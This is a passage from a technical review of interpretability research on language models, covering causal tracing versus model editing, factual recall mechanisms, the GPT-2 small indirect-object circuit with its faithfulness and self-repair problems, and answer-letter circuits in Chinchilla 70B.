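The average tracing effect and average edit success can peak in the same layers even if the two are unrelated across individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares them fact by fact. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing a layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer.

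They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five MLP layers at a time. Then they used ROME to write in a false answer at one of nine layers, and scored the edit by how far it moved the false answer's probability towards 1:

rewrite score = (after − before) / (1 − before)

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was near zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing had located many facts at layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits to the layers in between also changed them.

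The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variance is probably the difference between the last layer and all the others. ROME scored above 96% on average at every other layer tested, and when almost every edit succeeds, tracing has little left to predict. But tracing also added little on a measure with more room to vary, which was how well ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases. Layer explained 27.9% of the variance in that measure, and adding tracing raised this to only 30.3%.

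Hase and colleagues then tried to rescue the link. Writing in a new fact might simply be the wrong test, so they designed four other editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely:

- *Tracing reversal* makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noised.
- *Fact erasure* lowers the probability of the true answer.
- *Fact amplification* raises it.
- *Fact forcing* makes the model give the true answer even when the subject is noised, as tracing does.

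They ran each task with ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of one or five layers. For each task, the table gives the share of variance in rewrite scores explained for a method where tracing helped most.

| Editing task | Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in a false fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
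| Tracing reversal | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Fact erasure | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Fact amplification | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Even for fact forcing, someone editing the model would do better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

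### Storage and passage

This result may mean that editing is a poor test of localisation. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model output "Paris". If it succeeds, later layers can use an answer written at that place, but the original answer may have come from somewhere else. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about interchangeable layers, although ROME also worked well outside the middle layers.

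*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) connects rank-one edits like ROME's to the dormant pathways that patching part of an activation can open. This may explain how an edit could succeed at a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a clear case of edits misleading researchers, though it concerns truthfulness rather than stored facts. Earlier work had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as where the model represents truthfulness. Simple edits to those heads made its answers more truthful, while similar edits to random heads mostly did not. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning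 that wasn't limited to a few heads. Editing a single head was enough for five of 24 heads picked at random. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success at one place is very weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

The other reading is that causal tracing shows where information passes, not where the model stores it. Suppose restoring the vector at "le" brings back "Seattle". The vector might already contain the city, or it might only identify the subject as the Space Needle, with later layers still to look up the city. Restoring the whole vector has the same effect under both algorithms, so it can't distinguish them. The frozen-MLP experiment narrows the possibilities by showing that the middle MLPs contribute something. But they could be helping to recognise that "Space", "Need" and "le" together name a landmark, which is also necessary for the answer.

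Hase and colleagues lean towards this second reading. They still think tracing is informative about which activations carry factual information, but that it answers a different question from editing. The two readings are compatible, and together they imply that Meng and colleagues have good evidence that the subject's last token matters and that middle MLPs do something important there, but little evidence about which weights hold a given fact.

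### Recall in three steps

The mismatch between tracing and editing led Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how information moves during recall. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their main tool was attention knockout, which stops one token position from attending to another over a range of layers. They set the relevant scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which made the corresponding attention weights zero.

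Tracing restores the contents of a position in a damaged run to find states that are enough to repair it. Knockout instead blocks a route between two positions in a normal run to find connections that the run depends on. One weakness of knockout is that information may already have crossed at an earlier layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

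Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut that probability by 35–45%, in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and then information about the subject.

The subject's vector at this point can be converted into scores over the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final vector, to see what it contains. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero reduced this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers. This suggests an answer to the question that tracing left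 open: the MLPs add facts about the subject as well as recognising its name. But the conversion is only approximate, especially in early layers, and words related to a subject aren't necessarily facts about it.

The answer was usually not at the top of that list. Its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Attention layers then promoted it. For 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL added an update at the last position, and the top token in that update was the model's final answer. In about 30% of these cases, Geva and colleagues also found an attention head whose weights link the subject to the answer, so attention weights seem to store part of the association.

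Their algorithm therefore has three steps. Early MLPs enrich the subject's vector with many attributes, the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads there use the relation to extract the right attribute. This is more specific than Meng and colleagues' account, in which attention only copies what the MLPs have recalled. The evidence for the order of the steps is stronger than the evidence that attention heads use the relation to extract the attribute. The main experiments do not include a direct test of this, which would patch the relation from one prompt into another about the same subject and check that the model now gives the matching attribute.

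The account also applies only to facts that a model learned in training. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt supplies the fact: "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" Patching the word "dog" in the question recovered none of the answer in either of two models, while patching "Pepper" recovered all of it until the late layers.

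### Knowledge localisation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, used it to select seven neighbouring layers in each of six models, including layers 2–8 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of applied interpretability by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites Meng and colleagues as part of the evidence that certain weights "densely encode specific factual knowledge". Most newer experiments suggest a more complicated picture.

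The layer that causal tracing picks can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. These are a few examples, not a systematic test, but a method for finding where a model stores a fact should not give results eight layers apart for prompts about the same fact.

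The type of component that contributes most also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token. It also argues that Meng and colleagues' freezing experiment does not suppress attention enough to measure its contribution properly. Results from 2022 had hinted at this difference between models, since early attention showed up more clearly in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL.

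Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ran the most direct successor to the original experiment in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For each fact, they looked for a small set of layers that is enough to process the subject. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the subject's vector needs no more processing. They did this by copying the vector from that layer into all later ones and checking that the model still output "German". Then they tried skipping earlier layers by feeding the vector straight into a later layer and giving the skipped layers vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still output "German", the skipped layers weren't needed.

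In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers that worked, usually longer and deeper in the network. This fits Meng and colleagues' view that information accumulates over layers, but counts against looking for a single layer that holds a fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits succeed when they alter a necessary stage of processing, wherever the knowledge is stored. But skipping layers creates unnatural states, so the model may not ordinarily use every path that works under patching.

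The layers with large tracing effects are sometimes also the ones where editing works best. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation across layers between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing effects were small. Like Meng and colleagues' comparison, this one is across layers, so even the 0.98 correlation does not show that tracing can pick the best layer for editing an individual fact.

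None of these studies could check its results against known locations, since nobody knows where an ordinary model stores its facts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created known locations by planting the knowledge themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details. They split the people into groups and let training on each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of most of the model's weights. They then tested existing methods for making a model forget. Judging by the models' answers, these methods appeared to work, but they mostly missed the weights that held the details, and attacks could recover the information. A simple method aimed at the right weights erased the details much more robustly.

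So knowing where a model stores something can be very useful, at least for deleting it. That doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who showed that tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work. They mostly tested overwriting a fact, which doesn't show whether the old one is still there. But scattered, randomly chosen weights are an artificial kind of storage, and ordinary training may spread facts over weights that also have many other functions.

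## Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in any language model is in GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers and 124 million parameters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They attributed the behaviour to 26 attention heads and described the steps those heads carry out. GPT-2 small is much less capable than the models people use now, but researchers still judge new patching methods by how well they recover these heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. Any flaw in the circuit, or in how Wang and colleagues tested it, therefore affects a lot of later work.

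The circuit is so well known that GPT-5 can recite parts of it. One of its answers, printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), lists the main groups of heads and some of their numbers, though it credits Anthropic with Redwood Research's work. An AI agent that seems to discover this circuit may therefore only be repeating what it learned in training.

### The task and the claimed algorithm

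Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it counts any word other than the right name as a mistake.

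According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit carries out three steps:

1. Identify the names that have already appeared (Mary, John, John).
2. Rule out any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

### Path patching

Ordinary patching of a head's output changes the input to everything after it, so the result doesn't show whether the head affects the model's output directly or through a later head. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these routes. It changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver.

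The receiver can be one part of a head. An attention head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at every position it can read from. The match between the query and each key determines how much attention the head gives to that key's position, and the values hold the information that the head moves. An earlier head can therefore influence a later head's query, keys or values, and path patching can test each of these effects separately.

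The second prompt replaces the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repetition. To test whether one head affects another's query, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its saved original output. The MLPs recompute.
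3. Record the query that the receiver would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only that query, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched run, and average over many prompts.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route through them but leaves routes through MLPs open, so even a "direct" connection in the resulting circuit may include some processing by MLPs.

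Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. When they patched each head's direct path to the logits, three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused large drops in the logit difference. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed the vectors for many names through each head's weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads Name Movers.

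Next they looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries and found four in layers 7 and 8. When they patched these connections, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four heads from layers 7 and 8 "S-Inhibition heads", where S stands for the subject, John. They then traced what feeds those heads, and repeated this step back to the first layer. The table lists all the heads they found, where 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

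| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
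| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more when the Name Movers are ablated |

Nobody knows why the model has heads that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty for mistakes during training.

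The table contains no MLPs because Wang and colleagues never removed them when they tested the circuit. The logit difference was −1.1 when every MLP after the first layer was ablated, meaning the wrong name had the higher logit. The 26 heads therefore cannot do the task by themselves.

### A name or a position

The S-Inhibition heads could steer the Name Movers by passing on the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (where "John" first appeared). To tell these possibilities apart, Wang and colleagues patched in the four heads' outputs from altered sentences. Some swapped the two names in the opening clause, some changed which name was repeated, and some used random names in the same positions.

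The results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is +1 if the patched signal matches the original sentence and −1 if it is reversed. "Name" is coded the same way, with 0 for a random name. The measured logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact, 1.77 with only the name reversed, −0.99 with only the position reversed, and −3.16 with both reversed. Reversing the position alone was enough to make the model choose the wrong name.

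This experiment is some of the study's best evidence for an algorithm because it manipulates two proposed variables and shows how their effects combine. It also changes the account of the second of the three steps, in which the model rules out "John". The S-Inhibition heads do this mostly by passing on a position in the sentence rather than the name itself. The Duplicate Token and Induction heads seem to supply that position. Patching their outputs with altered positions had at least 88% as much effect as patching the S-Inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name and keeping its position had less than 8% as much. Wang and colleagues did not work out how these heads encode the position.

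They also used the algorithm to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, it preferred "John" 0.4% of the time. The prediction was right, but taken literally, the three steps rule out both names and give no answer. The model still preferred "Mary" in more than three-quarters of cases, so it must be using something else as well. The researchers noticed that the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account does not cover.

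### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A hand-built circuit might leave out important parts or include irrelevant ones, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests, which many later papers adopted in some form. All three use mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over three-name prompts built from the same template.

**Faithfulness** measures how much of the behaviour survives when the experimenter ablates every head outside the circuit. With those heads ablated, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

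**Completeness** means that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one. A circuit with just one of them would be perfectly faithful, but if that mechanism is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails and the model still works. Experimenters therefore test completeness by removing the same set of heads from both and comparing them again, for as many sets as possible. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups from the table, the circuit and the model stayed close. When they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is clearly incomplete, but the sets that show this mix heads from several groups, so it is hard to tell what is missing.

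**Minimality** means that every head is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first so that removing that head would then make a difference. Every head passed, but the test was lenient, since some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a smaller circuit that leaves out half of the published circuit's heads, including all the Backup and Negative Name Movers. Its average logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, which makes it more faithful than the published circuit. But it does much worse when random sets of heads or whole groups of them are removed. A good faithfulness score alone is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is the right one.

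### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure also depends on choices that have little to do with the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This result is awkward because this version of the test matches the original hypothesis best. Using outputs from individual three-name prompts instead of averages and ignoring token positions each lowered the scores. Some variants gave scores below 0%.

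The score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first.

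Large errors in both directions can also cancel out in an average. The circuit matches the model well on average but often not on individual prompts, where the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Average activations over the three-name prompts still contain the information that a name should come next, so a circuit tested with them doesn't have to compute it. Setting activations to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that supply it. Neither choice is wrong, but the two scores measure different things, so a result such as "87% faithful" is incomplete unless the paper also states which ablation it used.

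### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers by accident. To check that they had found every Name Mover, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to contribute more. Even one of the Negative Name Movers, head 10.7, now helped the right answer. The researchers expanded the circuit to include the eight strongest heads that weren't already in another group, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behaved much like Name Movers.

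This is a serious problem for ablation. Someone who ablated the Name Movers and checked only the output would conclude that they hardly matter, even though they produce most of the answer in the intact model. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards it for having backups.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that followed the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla and was trained without dropout. To assess each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They also measured how much that logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output from a different prompt and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the change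 was smaller than the direct contribution, although we might expect it to be larger because the replacement can also disrupt later layers.

The later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than usual. Late MLPs, which usually lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less when an earlier layer had raised it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct loss explained 92% of the variance in compensation, though the compensation made up for only part of the loss.

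This shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have encouraged self-repair in GPT-2. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by chance, which would also favor networks with spare parts. They ablated whole layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether particular heads act as backups for others.

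An ablation can therefore have no effect for at least three reasons. The component may be irrelevant, a later component may normally cancel its contribution, or a later component may replace that contribution when it is missing.

### Interaction effects

Self-repair is one reason why noising and denoising disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show exactly how the two are related. Denoising measures what they call the pure indirect effect of a component. Noising measures that effect plus an interaction effect:

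INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

As in the earlier table of effects, a is the clean prompt, a′ is the corrupted prompt, and M(a) is the component's activation on the clean prompt.

Consider two redundant heads, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Let the output be 1 if at least one of them has its clean activation and 0 otherwise. Patching the first head gives these results:

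| Run | First head | Second head | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | clean | clean | 1 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | corrupted | clean | 1 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | clean | corrupted | 1 |
| Y(a′) | corrupted | corrupted | 0 |

Noising gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the head looks useless, while denoising gives 1 − 0 = 1, so the head looks solely responsible. The interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which accounts for the whole difference between the two results. If the model needed both heads, the two middle runs would give 0, so noising would give 1, denoising would give 0, and the interaction would be +1.

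Both patterns appear in the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names for the corrupted ones. The three Name Movers ranked highest by denoising. When ranked by noising instead, head 9.9 fell from 1st to 12th and head 9.6 from 2nd to 142nd, which made head 9.6 look like one of the most harmful in the model. The four backup heads that resemble Name Movers also dropped.

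The Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction heads showed the opposite pattern. Noising placed all nine in the top 26, but denoising placed only one there. For example, Induction head 5.5 had an effect of 1.08 by noising and 0.02 by denoising. This makes sense because the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". The Name Movers have no "Mary" to copy, so restoring a pointer to the repeated name can't help much. Keeping only the top 26 heads by either method would therefore lose an important part of the circuit.

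The size of the interaction depends on how different the prompts are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the final output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how curved the later computation is. For a one-dimensional example, let the component and the bypass each go from 0 to 1, and let the output be the square of their sum. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, which is the second derivative of the square (2) times the two changes (1 and 1). If the output were simply the sum, the second derivative and the interaction would both be zero.

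Very similar prompts should produce small interactions, so noising and denoising should rank components in much the same order. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores for heads was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

The obvious remedy is to use similar prompts, but this can miss some heads. When the names were swapped, none of the four Induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising. This would fit the earlier results if the names trade places throughout the sentence, because the repeated name would then be in the same position in both prompts and the pointer would not change.

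Groups of heads also interact. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, which is less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 in the circuit. Ablating the remaining heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. Whether these heads help or hurt the right answer therefore depends on the state of the circuit, so no single score can describe their importance. The 1.44 is also about three times the gap of 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported, which is another sign that faithfulness depends heavily on how the heads are ablated.

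Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cast doubt on some of the "backup" labels. If a head is a backup, its effect should grow when the Name Movers are gone. The effect barely changed for three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10). It grew from 0.05 to 0.31 for 10.2, and 11.2 switched from hurting the answer to helping it. These are total effects from patching, while Wang and colleagues chose the heads by their direct effects under mean ablation, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but "backup" seems to describe some of the eight heads much better than others.

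Artificial test models may not reveal any of these problems. Tracr compiles a known program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use these models to check whether a method finds the right circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method can do well on these models and still fail on GPT-2.

### Does a head's effect carry over?

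As explained earlier, patching one head at a time can't show how two heads' effects combine, because it never replaces both outputs together. If replacing a Name Mover's output lowers the logit difference by 2.0, the replacement might have a different effect after a change to an S-Inhibition head. Readers of a circuit diagram can easily miss this when they combine separate measurements.

Kadu and colleagues tested this directly with a four-point contrast, the interaction formula for two heads introduced earlier. Each head's output stays fixed unless the experimenter replaces it. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 with neither output replaced, 2.8 with only the S-Inhibition head's replaced, 1.0 with only the Name Mover's replaced, and 0.85 with both replaced. Replacing the Name Mover's output lowers the logit difference by 2.0 when the S-Inhibition head's output is unchanged and by 1.95 when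 it is also replaced. The contrast is 0.85 − 2.8 − 1.0 + 3.0 = 0.05, or 2.5% of the Name Mover's original effect.

The real results were about this small. Kadu and colleagues paired each of the four S-Inhibition heads with each of the three Name Movers on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 combinations passed their checks. Each combination had 256 pairs of replacement outputs. In the median combination, the root-mean-square contrast over these pairs was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Individual pairs could have much larger contrasts, and the median of the combinations' largest contrasts was 17.4%.

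They then registered a prediction about size and tested it on 24 new prompts from eight other templates. All eight templates met both limits, 0.10 logits and 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effects. These limits are looser than they sound. The 0.10-logit limit is more than ten times the typical contrast in the original data. The full range was about six and a half times the typical effect, so 1% of it is roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

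The planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Kadu and colleagues paired the same Name Movers with four early heads that have no known role in the task. Most of the control contrasts were too close to rounding error to measure reliably. Only 111 of 268 exceeded it by the required factor of ten, compared with all 281 for the published pairs. The control heads also sit in layers 0–3 and the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7–8, so even a clear difference might reflect depth instead of role. Because the registered plan required every criterion to pass, Kadu and colleagues treat the whole result as exploratory.

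A small contrast here is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. In the published circuit, an S-Inhibition head works by changing where a Name Mover attends, and therefore what it writes. Kadu and colleagues fixed the Name Mover's output, which excludes that influence. They tested only whether the rest of the model combines the two heads' outputs roughly by addition, and on these prompts it usually does.

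### Several circuits for one behaviour

All of this work examines one circuit that people found by hand. Automated methods now produce circuits much faster. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between such circuits reflect differences in how the model works. They used a simpler task, in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then sees its beginning again and must copy the word that came next. The rule is the same for common and rare words, so they compared separate circuits for words of different frequencies. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using ACDC, a method that patches connections one after another and discards those that make little difference.

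The circuits differed mostly because of the extraction process. In the largest model, two circuits for different frequency bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, and two circuits for the same band, extracted from fresh samples of words, shared only 39%.

The differences also had little to do with word frequency. Connections found only in one band's circuit improved performance on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found separate mechanisms in those models.

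Many circuit studies would have missed this because they keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, even those the method discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping these discarded connections raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The list of connections seems to be the least reliable part of a circuit for claims about algorithms, while the broad roles were more stable. The copying task relies on Previous Token and Induction heads, the same types that Wang and colleagues found, and the circuits for every frequency band contained 85–100% of that mechanism. However, these tests treat each head or MLP as a single unit, so they could miss differences in how a head processes rare and common words.

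## Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B, and the cost of patching at scale

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so researchers can easily patch every one. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, has 5,120, or 64 in each of its 80 layers. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the same methods work on a model that large. They found fairly easily which heads output the answer, but had more trouble working out what information those heads use.

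### Knowing the answer and finding its letter

The task is MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options each. The prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be A, B, C or D. The model has to identify the right answer and find the letter beside it.

Smaller models seem to fail at matching the right answer to its letter. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 26% of the questions right when scored on the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when scored on the text of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter version got 68% and 65%, respectively. On artificial questions that only asked which option matched a given word, only the largest model did better than chance. Lieberum and colleagues therefore studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, rather than how it knows the answer.

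The researchers began with a method that takes much less compute than patching. The components' contributions add up to the logits, so the researchers could calculate from a single run how much each component directly adds to each letter's logit, holding a final rescaling fixed. They subtracted the average over the four letters, so a component that raises all four equally scores zero. Across 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter.

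These figures don't include how later layers respond, so Lieberum and colleagues then patched each of the 45 components. They ran the model on one question, inserted the component's output from a question with a different correct letter, and measured how much the logit of that letter rose. The results matched the direct contributions only loosely. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched, and almost all 45 had negative effects when the second question's answer was B. The researchers could not explain either result, though they suspected that self-repair was distorting some of the measurements.

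Patching all 45 components together worked better and recovered most of the model's performance. But the researchers had chosen these components because their outputs make up most of the right letter's logit, so this result mainly confirms that they had found the last step of the computation.

The most interesting of the 32 heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, attend from the last token to the right letter and raise its logit. The information that directs them to this letter can't come from the letter's own token, because that token comes before the text of its answer and can't receive information from later tokens.

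Path patching pointed to a few earlier heads, which the researchers call content gatherers. The clearest is head 18 in layer 24, which had a small direct contribution but a very large effect when patched. The proposed algorithm is:

1. Content gatherers attend from the last token to the text of the right answer, and record at the last token which option it is.
2. Correct letter heads use this record as a query, which matches the key at the right letter.
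3. They copy that letter to the output.

The study does not explain how the content gatherers recognise the right answer. It also does not rule out that some heads find the answer in a different way. The letter D, for example, comes after the text of options A to C, so its vector could record that one of them was right. A head could find the answer by comparing this information across the letters, and one head's attention pattern suggests that it might do so.

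### Three dimensions and a change of labels

Lieberum and colleagues then asked whether the record in step 1 contains the letter itself or something more general, such as "the third item in the list". They collected the correct letter heads' queries and keys from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and found the three directions in which the remaining vectors varied most. These directions captured 65–80% of the variation. Patching in attention computed from only these three had the same effect as using the full vectors.

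The averages of four groups, measured from their common centre, always fit into three dimensions, as the corners of a tetrahedron do, so the number three is less surprising than it may seem. The experiment does show that the heads can select between A, B, C and D without using the rest of the variation.

With those labels, the third item is always C, so the two explanations make the same predictions. The researchers therefore tried other labels. With random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and the correct-letter heads barely seemed to contribute. Changing the punctuation between options made little difference.

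So the record seems to reflect partly an item's position in the list and partly the specific letters. The queries and keys for unfamiliar labels pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. Lieberum and colleagues described the heads' operation in a few lines of code, with a variable for the number of the right item, but warned that such variable names are only approximately correct. If they had patched only ordinary prompts, they would have had no reason to doubt that the record reflects position alone.

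### Choosing an option before its letter

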